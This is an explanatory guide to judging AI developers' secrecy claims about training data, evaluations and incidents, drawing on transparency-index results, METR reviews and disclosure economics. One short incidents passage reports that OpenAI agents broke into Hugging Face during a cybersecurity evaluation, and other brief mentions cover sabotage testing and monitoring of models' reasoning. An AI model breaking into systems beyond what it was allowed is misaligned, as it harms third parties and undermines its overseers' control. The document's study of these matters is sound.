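# How to judge secrecy claims by AI developers: training data, evaluations and incidents

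## What AI developers publish, what they withhold and who can see the rest

Developers of the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, usually publish test scores and an account of their safety precautions around the time they release a model. They say less about the data the model learned from, how they ran the tests, and what has gone wrong since the release. When asked for more, they may answer that the material is a trade secret, or that publishing it would help an attacker. A secrecy claim is a refusal to publish that comes with a reason like these. Some secrecy claims are sound, and others mostly keep the company out of trouble. Outsiders find it hard to tell them apart because they can't see the withheld material.

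How much a company withholds is partly its own choice. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM was the only one of 13 companies scored for a 2025 transparency index that gave outsiders enough detail to replicate its training data and let auditors and others see the data itself. It is less clear whether a company developing the most advanced models could disclose as much without giving up more than IBM did.

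### Training data

Training data is the material from which a model learns: web pages, books, code, images, conversations with users, examples labelled by people, and synthetic data generated by other software. Copyright holders want to know whether a developer copied their work, privacy advocates want to know whether the data includes personal information, and researchers want to know whether the mixture accounts for a model's biases. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, adds that customers could use such facts to choose between systems. Orr also argues that a bare inventory would omit the important part, which is why the developer chose one source over another. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, and outsiders do not know what determines which pages those crawlers fetch first.

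A competitor with an inventory of a developer's training data could skip some of the expensive trial and error needed to settle on sources, proportions and filters. A list of works could also help copyright lawyers identify potential plaintiffs. Copyright suits have given developers an incentive to say little about their datasets, as Orr notes, so commercial and legal motives are especially hard to separate here. Attackers who know which websites feed a model can plant material there in the hope of corrupting the next version.

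Some of the information people ask developers for may not exist. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) says a proposed California duty to identify the copyrighted works in a training set would demand "information that often does not exist". The article opposes the bill, but the point is plausible because web pages seldom come with a reliable record of who owns them. Developers are much more likely to have a list of the datasets they used, so failing to publish a list of works is weaker evidence of hiding something than failing to publish a list of datasets.

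### Evaluations

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it might cause harm. Some resemble school exams. In others, testers try to persuade the model to help with a weapon, or give it a simulated office job and watch for sabotage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the testing as largely opaque to users, insurers, investors and policymakers, who all have a stake in the results.

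Developers publish more about evaluations than about data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies tend to disclose tests of abilities and risks but give limited detail on how they ran them, and that outsiders struggle to reproduce the tests. Reporting is also weak on whether test questions appeared in the training data, and a score is hard to check without that information and the test method.

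Detailed results can show a competitor where to spend its money. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes metrics on several stages of training, the computing power devoted to each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a believable reason to withhold figures like those on METR's list, but they are also the figures an outsider would most need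 in order to check METR's conclusions.

An attacker reading an evaluation wants to know which safeguards failed and what the tester typed to defeat them. A litigant wants to know the date of the test, because if it revealed a danger in March and the company released the model in April, the result is relevant to what the company knew.

### Incidents

An incident is an event in which a model acts against its operators' intentions, a safeguard fails, an intruder gets in, or a user comes to harm. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved and reasoned.

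People hurt by an incident want an explanation and perhaps compensation. Regulators want to know whether it could happen again, and other developers may have the same flaw without knowing it. Researchers want the raw material. In a July 2026 post, METR set out the questions a thorough outside investigation of a misbehaving agent should answer and the access it might need, which is much more than a press statement provides.

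The case for secrecy changes more over time for incidents than for data or tests. Details of a security hole are dangerous while it is open and much less so once the company has closed it, so a reason that justified silence for a week may not justify it for a year. A litigant's interest in the details does not fade in the same way, because a lawsuit may depend on when the company learned of the problem and what it did next. Rivals gain little technically from the details, though they might use the incident to win customers.

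### Channels and audiences

Information leaves a developer by several routes, and each has its own readers.

| Channel | What it carries | Who can read it | Who decides what goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper or technical report | Methods and results, sometimes the model's design | Everyone | The developer |
| System card (or model card) | A model's abilities, safety tests and limits | Everyone | The developer, subject to any legal minimum |
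| Safety framework | The developer's plan for assessing and reducing severe risks | Everyone | The developer, subject to any legal minimum |
| Training data summary | Sources and types of data, in outline | Everyone | The developer, under California or EU rules |
| Report to a regulator | Serious incidents, risk assessments | The agency, and sometimes the public | The law and the developer |
| Access for outside evaluators | Internal results, unreleased models, staff interviews | The evaluators; the public reads what they publish | The contract between the two |
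| Court filing | Documents and testimony in a dispute | The judge and the parties; the public too, unless a judge seals it | The parties and the judge |

A disclosure can be published in the right place and still reveal very little. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) explains that California's training data law covers 12 categories, including data sources, intellectual property status and personal information. OpenAI's summary under that law lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, but Orr points out that no copyright holder could tell from it whether their work was included. An illustrator who suspects that xAI's model Grok learned from a particular drawing may find a dataset source and a collection period to check, but *Can California force AI companies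 to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Stanford HAI also found DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba quite opaque, even though all three had released model weights, the numbers that make a model run.

The law has begun to set some minimum requirements for what AI developers must disclose. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys these rules.

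The third column of the table matters most for judging a secrecy claim. A company that refuses to publish a fact may still show it to an agency, an evaluator or a judge, which is much less secretive than showing it to nobody. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that a carefully chosen audience, such as a government agency or a certified auditor, may be appropriate for some information. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the same defence of Anthropic's own practice. Anthropic writes that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information", so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions.

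Under such an arrangement, the public can lose subtle information, such as how uncertain a developer is. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two, and gave METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording. In the private text, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought an overall speedup above two was plausible. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but considerably firmer than the company's actual view. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

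The value of a confidential review depends on the terms under which the reviewer works. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers usually grant access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered an earlier report from February, was written under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic redact the review or veto its publication, though Anthropic did neither. By October, the company had given six METR evaluators access similar to an employee's and had no veto over their reports, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

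Other reviewers have had less freedom. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that established partners decide what they publish, but that it keeps a right to sign off on reports by new firms still learning how its models work. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but does not want to approve whole reports, and that reviewers can say when it has made large cuts. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that no common standard exists for any of this.

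A reviewer's right to say that material was cut, and whether the cuts mattered, is very valuable to readers who cannot see that material. For example, after METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, METR staff member Sato listed the redactions: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of them affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a similar statement covering all four companies.

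Sharing secrets with a reviewer carries some risk, which a developer is entitled to weigh. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved can see information about unreleased models, and they use codenames. METR still reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

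### The reasons developers give

Five reasons cover most refusals.

- Trade secrets: the information is valuable because competitors do not have it, which is the argument xAI makes in court against California's training data law.
- Security: publication would help someone misuse the model, get round its safeguards or break into the company.
- Privacy: the material contains personal information about users, employees or people whose data ended up in the training set.
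- Contracts with others: the developer has promised a data supplier, a customer or a partner to keep the terms or the material confidential.
- Legal privilege: the material is a confidential communication with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice.

AI developers have a real commercial reason to withhold information as trade secrets. Other forms of intellectual property law give AI technology relatively little protection, and companies competing for the same engineers have turned to trade-secret suits against competitors and former employees, according to lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

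### Confidentiality and concealment

Principled confidentiality means withholding only what is needed to protect a named, legitimate interest. For example, a company might black out the working steps of an attack on its model but still disclose that the attack succeeded. Convenient concealment is withholding information when the main effect is to spare the developer blame, liability or embarrassment. If the company also blacked out the fact that the attack succeeded, that would be a fair example, provided nobody could use that fact to repeat the attack.

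A developer can have both motives for the same refusal. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. A list of pirated books in a training set, for example, would interest both a rival and a plaintiff. Outsiders cannot read motives, so they do better to check whether the developer named the interest it was protecting, how much it withheld, and whom it allowed to see the withheld material.

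The reason a developer gives for a redaction is only weak evidence of whether the redaction is justified. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and shown to METR. Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. METR still thought that disclosing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic to some degree without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although it also thought that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm.

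### The steps in judging a claim

1. List exactly what is missing, item by item, and note whether the developer has refused everyone or only the public.
2. Ask what the silence implies. A company with good news usually has a reason to share it, but the record may also be costly to produce, or may not exist.
3. Test the stated reason against the particular item. The topic may be sensitive while the missing sentence or figure is not.
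4. Check whether the law obliges the developer to disclose the item, to whom, and what it may redact.
5. Compare the claim with what came out later under legal pressure, and with how the developer has handled evaluations and incidents before, keeping a plaintiff's allegations apart from a court's findings.
6. Reach a verdict on each item, holding every developer to the same tests. The verdict can be mixed, or it can be that the evidence does not settle the question.

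## Listing exactly what has been withheld

The complaint that a developer "is secretive about its training data" is too vague to check, and the developer can answer it by pointing to whatever it has published. It is harder to evade specific questions, such as how much text the model learned from, which companies licensed data to the developer, and whether the developer trained on its customers' conversations. A reader can look up whether the developer answered each question in full, in part or not at all.

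A list of what a developer has withheld can start from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and other universities. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, like the ones behind ChatGPT.) The researchers scored developers on 100 questions, which they call indicators, in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025.

### How the index works

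*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* has 34 indicators on what goes into a model (such as data, computing power and money), 30 on the model itself and its tests, and 36 on what happens after release. Each indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what counts as an answer, and a sample answer. The notes matter most because they specify how precise the answer must be. For the size of the training data, one significant figure is enough, such as 4 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A developer might have a reason to withhold even that figure, but it can't fairly say it was asked to reveal everything about how it built the model.

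Two members of the team separately score every indicator as 1 or 0, then discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 scores. The companies then had a week to respond, and their clarifications and corrections raised the average score by almost ten points. An outsider compiling a list alone will probably also overstate how much is missing.

Marking each item as disclosed, partly disclosed or withheld works better than a score of 1 or 0, which hides partial answers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) uses a similar scale to audit what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about monitoring their models' written reasoning. Its "partial" mark typically means that the developer covered only one area or method, published the result in a research paper instead of the system card, or gave a summary in place of raw data. It helps to define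 "partly disclosed" this way before scoring. The paper also uses a scale from 1 to 5 but defines only the two ends, and it concedes that the middle scores are judgment calls.

It also helps to choose the items before looking at what the developer has published, so that nobody can accuse the list-maker of picking items because they were missing. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of disclosure about pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), took 24 of the index's indicators, kept their wording, and settled the selection before assessing any model.

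### "Not found" and "withheld"

Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 index: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The index team used public sources to write reports for six others: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The second group scored about half as much as the first on average. Part of the gap probably exists because the second group discloses less, since it also did worse on six indicators where any disclosure would have been easy to find, such as whether the model's weights are public. But a company writing its own report can also include facts that no search of public sources would have found. For 59% of the indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points.

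Searches also miss public information. The team built an AI agent to search the same sources. On average, it found relevant information that the human researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. "Not found" is therefore the accurate first entry for a missing item. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores developers on how they disclose changes to models already in use, similarly warns that a low score shows that public disclosure is absent and is not evidence of misconduct.

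To establish that information was withheld rather than missed, an evaluator has to ask the developer for it. In 2023 the Foundation Model Transparency Index team scored ten developers on what it could find in public, and they averaged 37 out of 100. For 2024 it asked developers to report on the same 100 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the 14 developers who replied disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The mean score rose to 58, largely because of these new answers.

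The companies gave those items to a university team that had no power to compel an answer, so they can't have thought the items needed much protection, although an outsider in 2023 could easily have listed them as secrets. Some of the answers were simply "no", as when several developers said for the first time that they had not used human labour to create training data. Others disclosed figures that sound more sensitive, such as the computing power used in training. The companies had probably not published the information earlier because nobody had asked, or publishing it was nobody's job, or they saw no benefit until there was a public ranking to do well in.

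Developers had received in writing the questions they left blank in 2024, so those blanks are much better evidence of a decision to withhold than a gap on a website. Bommasani and colleagues found persistent gaps on copyright status, access to data, data labour and the effects of models after release.

Anyone can send a developer an itemised request and record the date, the reply and the reason given for each refusal. Some reasons give a reader much more to test than others. In the 2025 index, Anthropic gave the same one-sentence reason for withholding information on 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google declined to disclose on 30, but for some of them it gave a reason specific to the item, such as the risk of data poisoning for training data and of reverse engineering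 for computing power and model design.

### How far transparency fell in 2025

The mean score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 to 40.69, which some accounts round to 40 and others to 41. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The index also reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024.

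Much of the fall in the mean comes from the team scoring a different set of companies. Five developers from 2024 dropped out, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. Among the companies scored both times, the mean fell much less.

| Companies compared | Mean in 2024 | Mean in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year (14, then 13) | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | about 55 | 49 |
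| The seven that wrote their own report in both years | about 56 | 54 |

The last row leaves out Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Even the small decline that remains is hard to interpret, because the indicators also changed. The team kept only nine, derived 36 from older ones and wrote 55 new ones. It also made several stricter. In 2024 a developer could earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

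The averages therefore don't show that the industry became much more secretive. They also obscure large changes in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while five of the seven companies in the last row lost points. Answers to the same question in both years are better evidence. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, then stopped giving a figure. Meta had disclosed the type and number of chips it trained on, then gave only the type and the total hours of use. These answers concern successive models, so something relevant may have changed in between, but each company had once considered the information safe to publish. Stanford HAI also points out that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, the model scored in 2025.

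The drop in participation is less ambiguous, although the team contacted more companies (23, up from 19). All seven that submitted reports had done so the year before, so half of the 2024 participants did not return. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, which is a strange objection because the top three scorers all sell to businesses.

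Stanford does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December 2026. *What Carries Forward?*, from October, still relied on the December 2025 reports, and the 2026 journal version of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the same edition. The scores describe models that were flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. A reader judging a current model can reuse the questions but has to look up the answers again.

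### IBM's Granite beside OpenAI's o3

The first 20 indicators all concern training data. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives IBM's Granite 3.3 all 20 points, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives o3 one. Both companies wrote their own answers, so OpenAI's blanks follow a direct question. With the three marks in place of 1 and 0, the main items look like this:

| Item | IBM, Granite 3.3 | OpenAI, o3 |
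|---|---|---|
| Ways of acquiring data | **Disclosed:** public datasets, crawling, licences, synthetic data | **Partly:** public internet data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers |
| Largest public datasets | **Disclosed:** names five | **Withheld** |
| Web crawler and how to opt out | **Disclosed** | **Disclosed:** GPTBot, which site owners can block |
| Products whose user data went into training | **Disclosed:** none | **Withheld** |
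| Companies that license data to it | **Disclosed:** OntoChem, Webhose, IEEE and Scale | **Withheld** |
| What it pays them | **Partly:** "a license fee" to three; a contract forbids details on Webhose | **Withheld** |
| How it cleaned the data | **Disclosed:** eight steps, with methods | **Partly:** mentions filtering for quality, personal information and harmful content |
| Size of the data | **Disclosed:** 12 trillion tokens | **Withheld** |
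| Languages and subjects | **Partly:** 80% English, 40% finance and business, before the final mix | **Withheld** |
| Outsiders with access to the data | **Disclosed:** an auditor, Schellman | **Withheld** |
| Enough detail to replicate the data | **Partly:** links to public datasets; some of IBM's own are private | **Withheld** |

OpenAI's summary under California's training data law also mentions licensed and synthetic data, which fills out the first row.

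IBM's perfect score slightly overstates how much it disclosed. Five of its 20 points came from answering "none" or "not applicable", because IBM said it used no customer data and acquired no new human-made data. Some of its answers describe Granite 3.0, an earlier version. IBM earned another point, on payments, partly by saying that a contract barred it from disclosing what it pays Webhose. OpenAI could have earned that point the same way if its contracts forbid disclosure, but it wrote "Not disclosed" and gave no reason.

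### What a competitor's disclosure proves

IBM's answers show that a developer can compile and publish these facts and stay in business. Granite would be a good counterexample if OpenAI argued that no developer could name its data suppliers, or that nobody tracks the languages in a training set.

The comparison is much weaker evidence of how much disclosure would harm OpenAI. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, and rivals would probably learn more from the data behind a leading model like o3 than from Granite's. IBM also sells to businesses that want assurances about where a model's data came from, so disclosure helps it make sales. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* promotes the score of 95 and the 23-point lead over the runner-up.

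IBM also withheld some of what a rival would most like to know. Its percentages for languages and subjects describe the documents before IBM sampled from them to make the final training mix. IBM's example therefore counts against OpenAI's refusal to give any breakdown, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should publish the exact proportions it trained on.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer were the five of the 13 companies that disclosed the size of their training data. Meta and DeepSeek compete with OpenAI for ordinary users, so their figures are stronger evidence than IBM's that a total can be published without serious harm. OpenAI could reply that both companies release their model weights and have less left to protect, but Writer doesn't release its weights and still published the figure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also examined 16 notable open releases and found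 that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for.

Precedents are easy to find. Even in 2023, when scores were low, for 82 of the 100 indicators at least one of the ten developers had disclosed enough to score. So how similar the two companies are and exactly what was disclosed matter more than whether a precedent exists. The best comparison is often the developer's own past, as with OpenAI and Azure.

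A few items have no precedent for disclosure. For example, none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. The overlap may be hard to measure, or every developer may prefer not to say whether its model was trained on the answers. Readers can't tell which explanation is right by comparing companies.

### Long documents that leave out the item

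An important omission from a long system card is easier to miss than the absence of a card. OpenAI published detailed results for o3 on launch day, including a 71% success rate on a set of real software problems and an average accuracy of 0.888 on a knowledge test across 13 languages, but it did not say how much those tests overlapped with the training data.

Several of OpenAI's answers to the index addressed a related question instead of the one asked. When asked for every stage in the model's development, it quoted a line about using ten times more computing power. When asked whether outsiders could reproduce its risk tests, it pointed to public code that did not seem to cover all of them. It also named several organisations that had early access to the model, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, but did not make clear whether the list was complete, an omission that readers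 may not notice when they see well-known names.

An item is also withheld when a company gives a reason instead of an answer, though the reason is useful because it can be tested. Google's reply on computing power was three sentences about trade secrets and security, with no figure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that answers had grown longer over the years, in part because companies now acknowledge or justify gaps they used to leave blank.

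A reader can find what has been withheld by writing the list first, then searching the document for each item and noting the page where the answer appears. If the developer gives examples, the item is only partly disclosed unless the developer says there are no others.

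## What silence suggests about the information withheld

A developer with flattering test results has a reason to publish them, so readers tend to suspect that any results it withholds are bad. Economists worked out this reasoning in the early 1980s, in work on salesmen and share prices. Under ideal conditions, a silent company has the worst possible news. Silence is weaker evidence of bad news if disclosure has drawbacks of its own or the company may not know the answer, and simple models give an idea of how much these factors matter.

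### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can be vague but can't lie, because the buyer will count the apples later. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Every seller with any apples, even a monopolist, therefore does best to state the true number.

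The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose their quality, q, is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the public values a silent company at the average quality of all silent companies.

1. If every company is silent, the average is 0.5, so companies above 0.5 gain by disclosing.
2. The companies still silent now average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 disclose too.
3. The average falls to 0.125, and so on, until only a company with a quality of zero has nothing to gain by disclosing.

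Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version of this result, called unraveling, for a seller who holds several pieces of information. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, the seller reveals everything that matters to the buyer, because the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable.

Buyers can be this sceptical only if they know something is missing. In Milgrom's model, a buyer can verify even a seller's claim to have reported everything it knows. Readers of a system card can rarely check such a claim, because they don't know how many tests the developer ran. Direct questions, like those in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, bring readers closer to the position of Milgrom's buyer, because everyone can see when a developer hasn't answered.

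Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to look at only a few results. The seller reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst result reported. This assumption is useful for reading a selection of scores, but only if the tests are comparable, such as one exam translated into many languages. It doesn't allow a reader to infer an unpublished result on biological weapons from a model's coding score.

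### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the argument. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) explains this cost as the harm a company suffers when competitors or others use the information. Silence then becomes ambiguous, because the news may be bad, or good but not good enough to outweigh that harm.

In this model, quality q is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosure has a cost c. A company that discloses is worth q − c, and a silent one is worth the average quality of the silent companies. If every company below a threshold t stays silent, that average is t/2. A company at the threshold does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. With a cost of 0.10, the threshold is 0.20 and the lowest fifth of companies stay silent. Their average quality is 0.10, which is low but above the minimum of 0.

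The threshold rises with the cost of disclosure. Smith notes in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that no company discloses once the cost is at least the gap between the best company and the average one, which is 0.5 here. A silent company is then as likely to be good as bad. This is one reason to interpret industry-wide silence carefully. Developers' shared silence about overlap between training data and test questions, for example, could mean that they all have bad news or that they all find disclosure too costly.

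### How liability changes the threshold

Suppose publishing also exposes a company to lawsuits, at an expected cost of 0.10. The total cost of disclosure is now 0.20, so the threshold rises to 0.40 and twice as many companies stay silent. A penalty for silence lowers the threshold. If a company loses s by staying silent, the equation becomes t − c = t/2 − s, so t = 2(c − s). With c back at 0.10 and a penalty of 0.05, the threshold is 0.10.

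| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Penalty for silence | Threshold | Average quality of silent companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial harm only | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Commercial harm and lawsuits | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Commercial harm and a penalty for silence | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In this model, a penalty of 0.10 would be enough to end silence altogether. Real fines work only if someone enforces them and they are large relative to what the company gains by withholding information.

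Silence is less damning in the second row than in the first, which seems to excuse a company that stays silent because it fears lawsuits. But the model uses the same legal cost for every company. In reality, a developer that trained on pirated books has much more to fear from publishing its sources than one that licensed everything. If companies with clean data can disclose at little risk, the silent ones will be worse than the table indicates. This inference isn't certain, because a developer with clean data might still fear weak lawsuits that are expensive to defend.

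Liability can also encourage developers to disclose information even when they face no penalty for silence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that terms of use contain a lot of information about how liability is divided between developers, the businesses deploying their models, and users. Developers have a reason to publish this information because it helps them defend themselves in court.

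If a company has to report serious incidents and reliably complies, the absence of a report suggests that none occurred. This inference is weaker if compliance is unreliable, and the company may also have missed an incident or decided that it fell outside the legal definition.

### When the company may not know

Some silence is hard to explain by commercial harm. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information that would move the share price but leave future earnings unchanged. One explanation is that outsiders can't tell whether a manager has the information. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops this case mathematically. A company that stays silent about bad news can be mistaken for one that has no news, because a company with no news can't prove it.

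Suppose each company has an 80% chance of knowing its quality, and disclosure is free. Out of 100 companies, 20 know nothing, and their average quality is 0.5. Of the 80 that know, those below the threshold t stay silent, and their average is t/2. The threshold equals the average of both groups together:

t = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8t × t/2) / (0.2 + 0.8t)

This simplifies to 0.4t² + 0.2t − 0.1 = 0, so t is about 0.31. Roughly 25 companies are hiding something and 20 have nothing to disclose, so there is about a 55% chance that a silent company is hiding something. This result changes greatly with how sure outsiders are that the company has something to disclose.

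| Chance that the company knows | Threshold | Share of silent companies hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 80% | 0.31 | 55% |
| 95% | 0.18 | 78% |

It helps to find out whether a developer has the information before drawing conclusions from its silence. A developer almost certainly knows how much text it trained a model on, but it may not know how well its safeguards work. In the 2025 index, only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how effective their risk mitigations were. The other ten companies may have disliked their results, or may never have run the tests. Refusing to say whether a test was run is harder to justify than refusing to share the results, because the answer is much less sensitive.

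A developer's ignorance can also be deliberate. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) mentions the theory that sellers sometimes avoid collecting data so that nobody can demand it later. A developer that skips an obvious safety test for this reason can truthfully say that it has no result to disclose.

Outsiders can sometimes discover afterwards that a company was withholding information. In Jung and Kwon's example, a company stays silent until investors learn bad news from another source, then releases information showing that the news is less bad than they feared. An AI developer would similarly reveal that it had withheld results if it answered a leak about a failed safety test with milder results from two months earlier. Without the earlier date, the results could have come from new tests run in response to the leak.

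### How people read silence in experiments

Unraveling depends on people treating silence as bad news. Jin and colleagues tested this assumption on 324 participants in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired the participants anonymously and showed one of them, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but could not lie. The other participant, the receiver, then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the secret number. If unraveling worked perfectly, senders would report every number above 1 and receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw no report.

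Senders reported about 95% of 4s and 5s and just over 80% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s. At those rates, more than four in five of the withheld numbers were 1s or 2s. Receivers underestimated how strongly silence indicated a low number.

| Group | Average guess after silence | Average true number |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| Changing roles, no feedback | 2.28 | 1.80 |
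| Changing roles, feedback after every round | 1.90 | 1.68 |
| The feedback group's last 15 rounds | 1.50 | 1.46 |

Senders understood this. They predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, and withholding a 2 was usually their most profitable choice. Receivers underestimated how often senders reported middling numbers. In the group with fixed roles, they thought senders had reported 27% of the 2s, but the true figure was 42%. Receivers still made this mistake after experience as a sender, and when the stakes were raised tenfold. Their guesses improved when they learned the true number after every round. Participants who saw only overall reporting rates, late in the session, guessed no better afterwards.

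People who read AI developers' documents are more like the groups without feedback. They rarely find out what a developer withheld, and when they do, it may be years later through a lawsuit. The experiment suggests that a developer with mediocre results can often gain by keeping quiet, so public suspicion alone probably won't force disclosure. A number game among students can't show how large this effect is for AI, and professional readers such as insurers may be more sceptical.

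Jin and colleagues cite similar evidence from real markets. Studies have found that lower-ranked MBA programmes are less likely to display their ranking online, and that film companies keep weaker films from critics until release without audiences fully inferring that the films are weak. Jin and colleagues also note that most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless the law requires it.

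### Where AI developers do not fit the models

The thresholds above only illustrate how the incentives work, because nobody has measured an AI developer's cost of disclosure on a scale from 0 to 1. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem (2026)* simulates the incentives around AI evaluation and lists transparency mandates among the policies such a simulation could examine. It presents the simulation as a way to identify which actors and information gaps matter, not as a forecast of how large the effects would be.

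The risk of disclosure also depends on what is disclosed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that developers use inside their own companies, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosure separately for capabilities, use, safety mitigations and governance. A developer could have a good reason to withhold details of a model's capabilities but a poor one to withhold who is responsible for its oversight.

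A bigger problem is that good news may be the most harmful kind for a company to disclose. Smith distinguishes good news that is specific to one company from good news that its rivals can use too. A developer gains by announcing a lead that competitors can't copy, but if it has found a cheap training method that anyone could adopt, publishing it gives the advantage away. Silence about how a developer trains its models may therefore conceal a success. Smith also describes a model by Wagenhofer in which very good news could provoke another party to harm the company, so the company discloses only moderate results. An AI developer with an unusually powerful model might likewise stay silent if it expected regulators to intervene.

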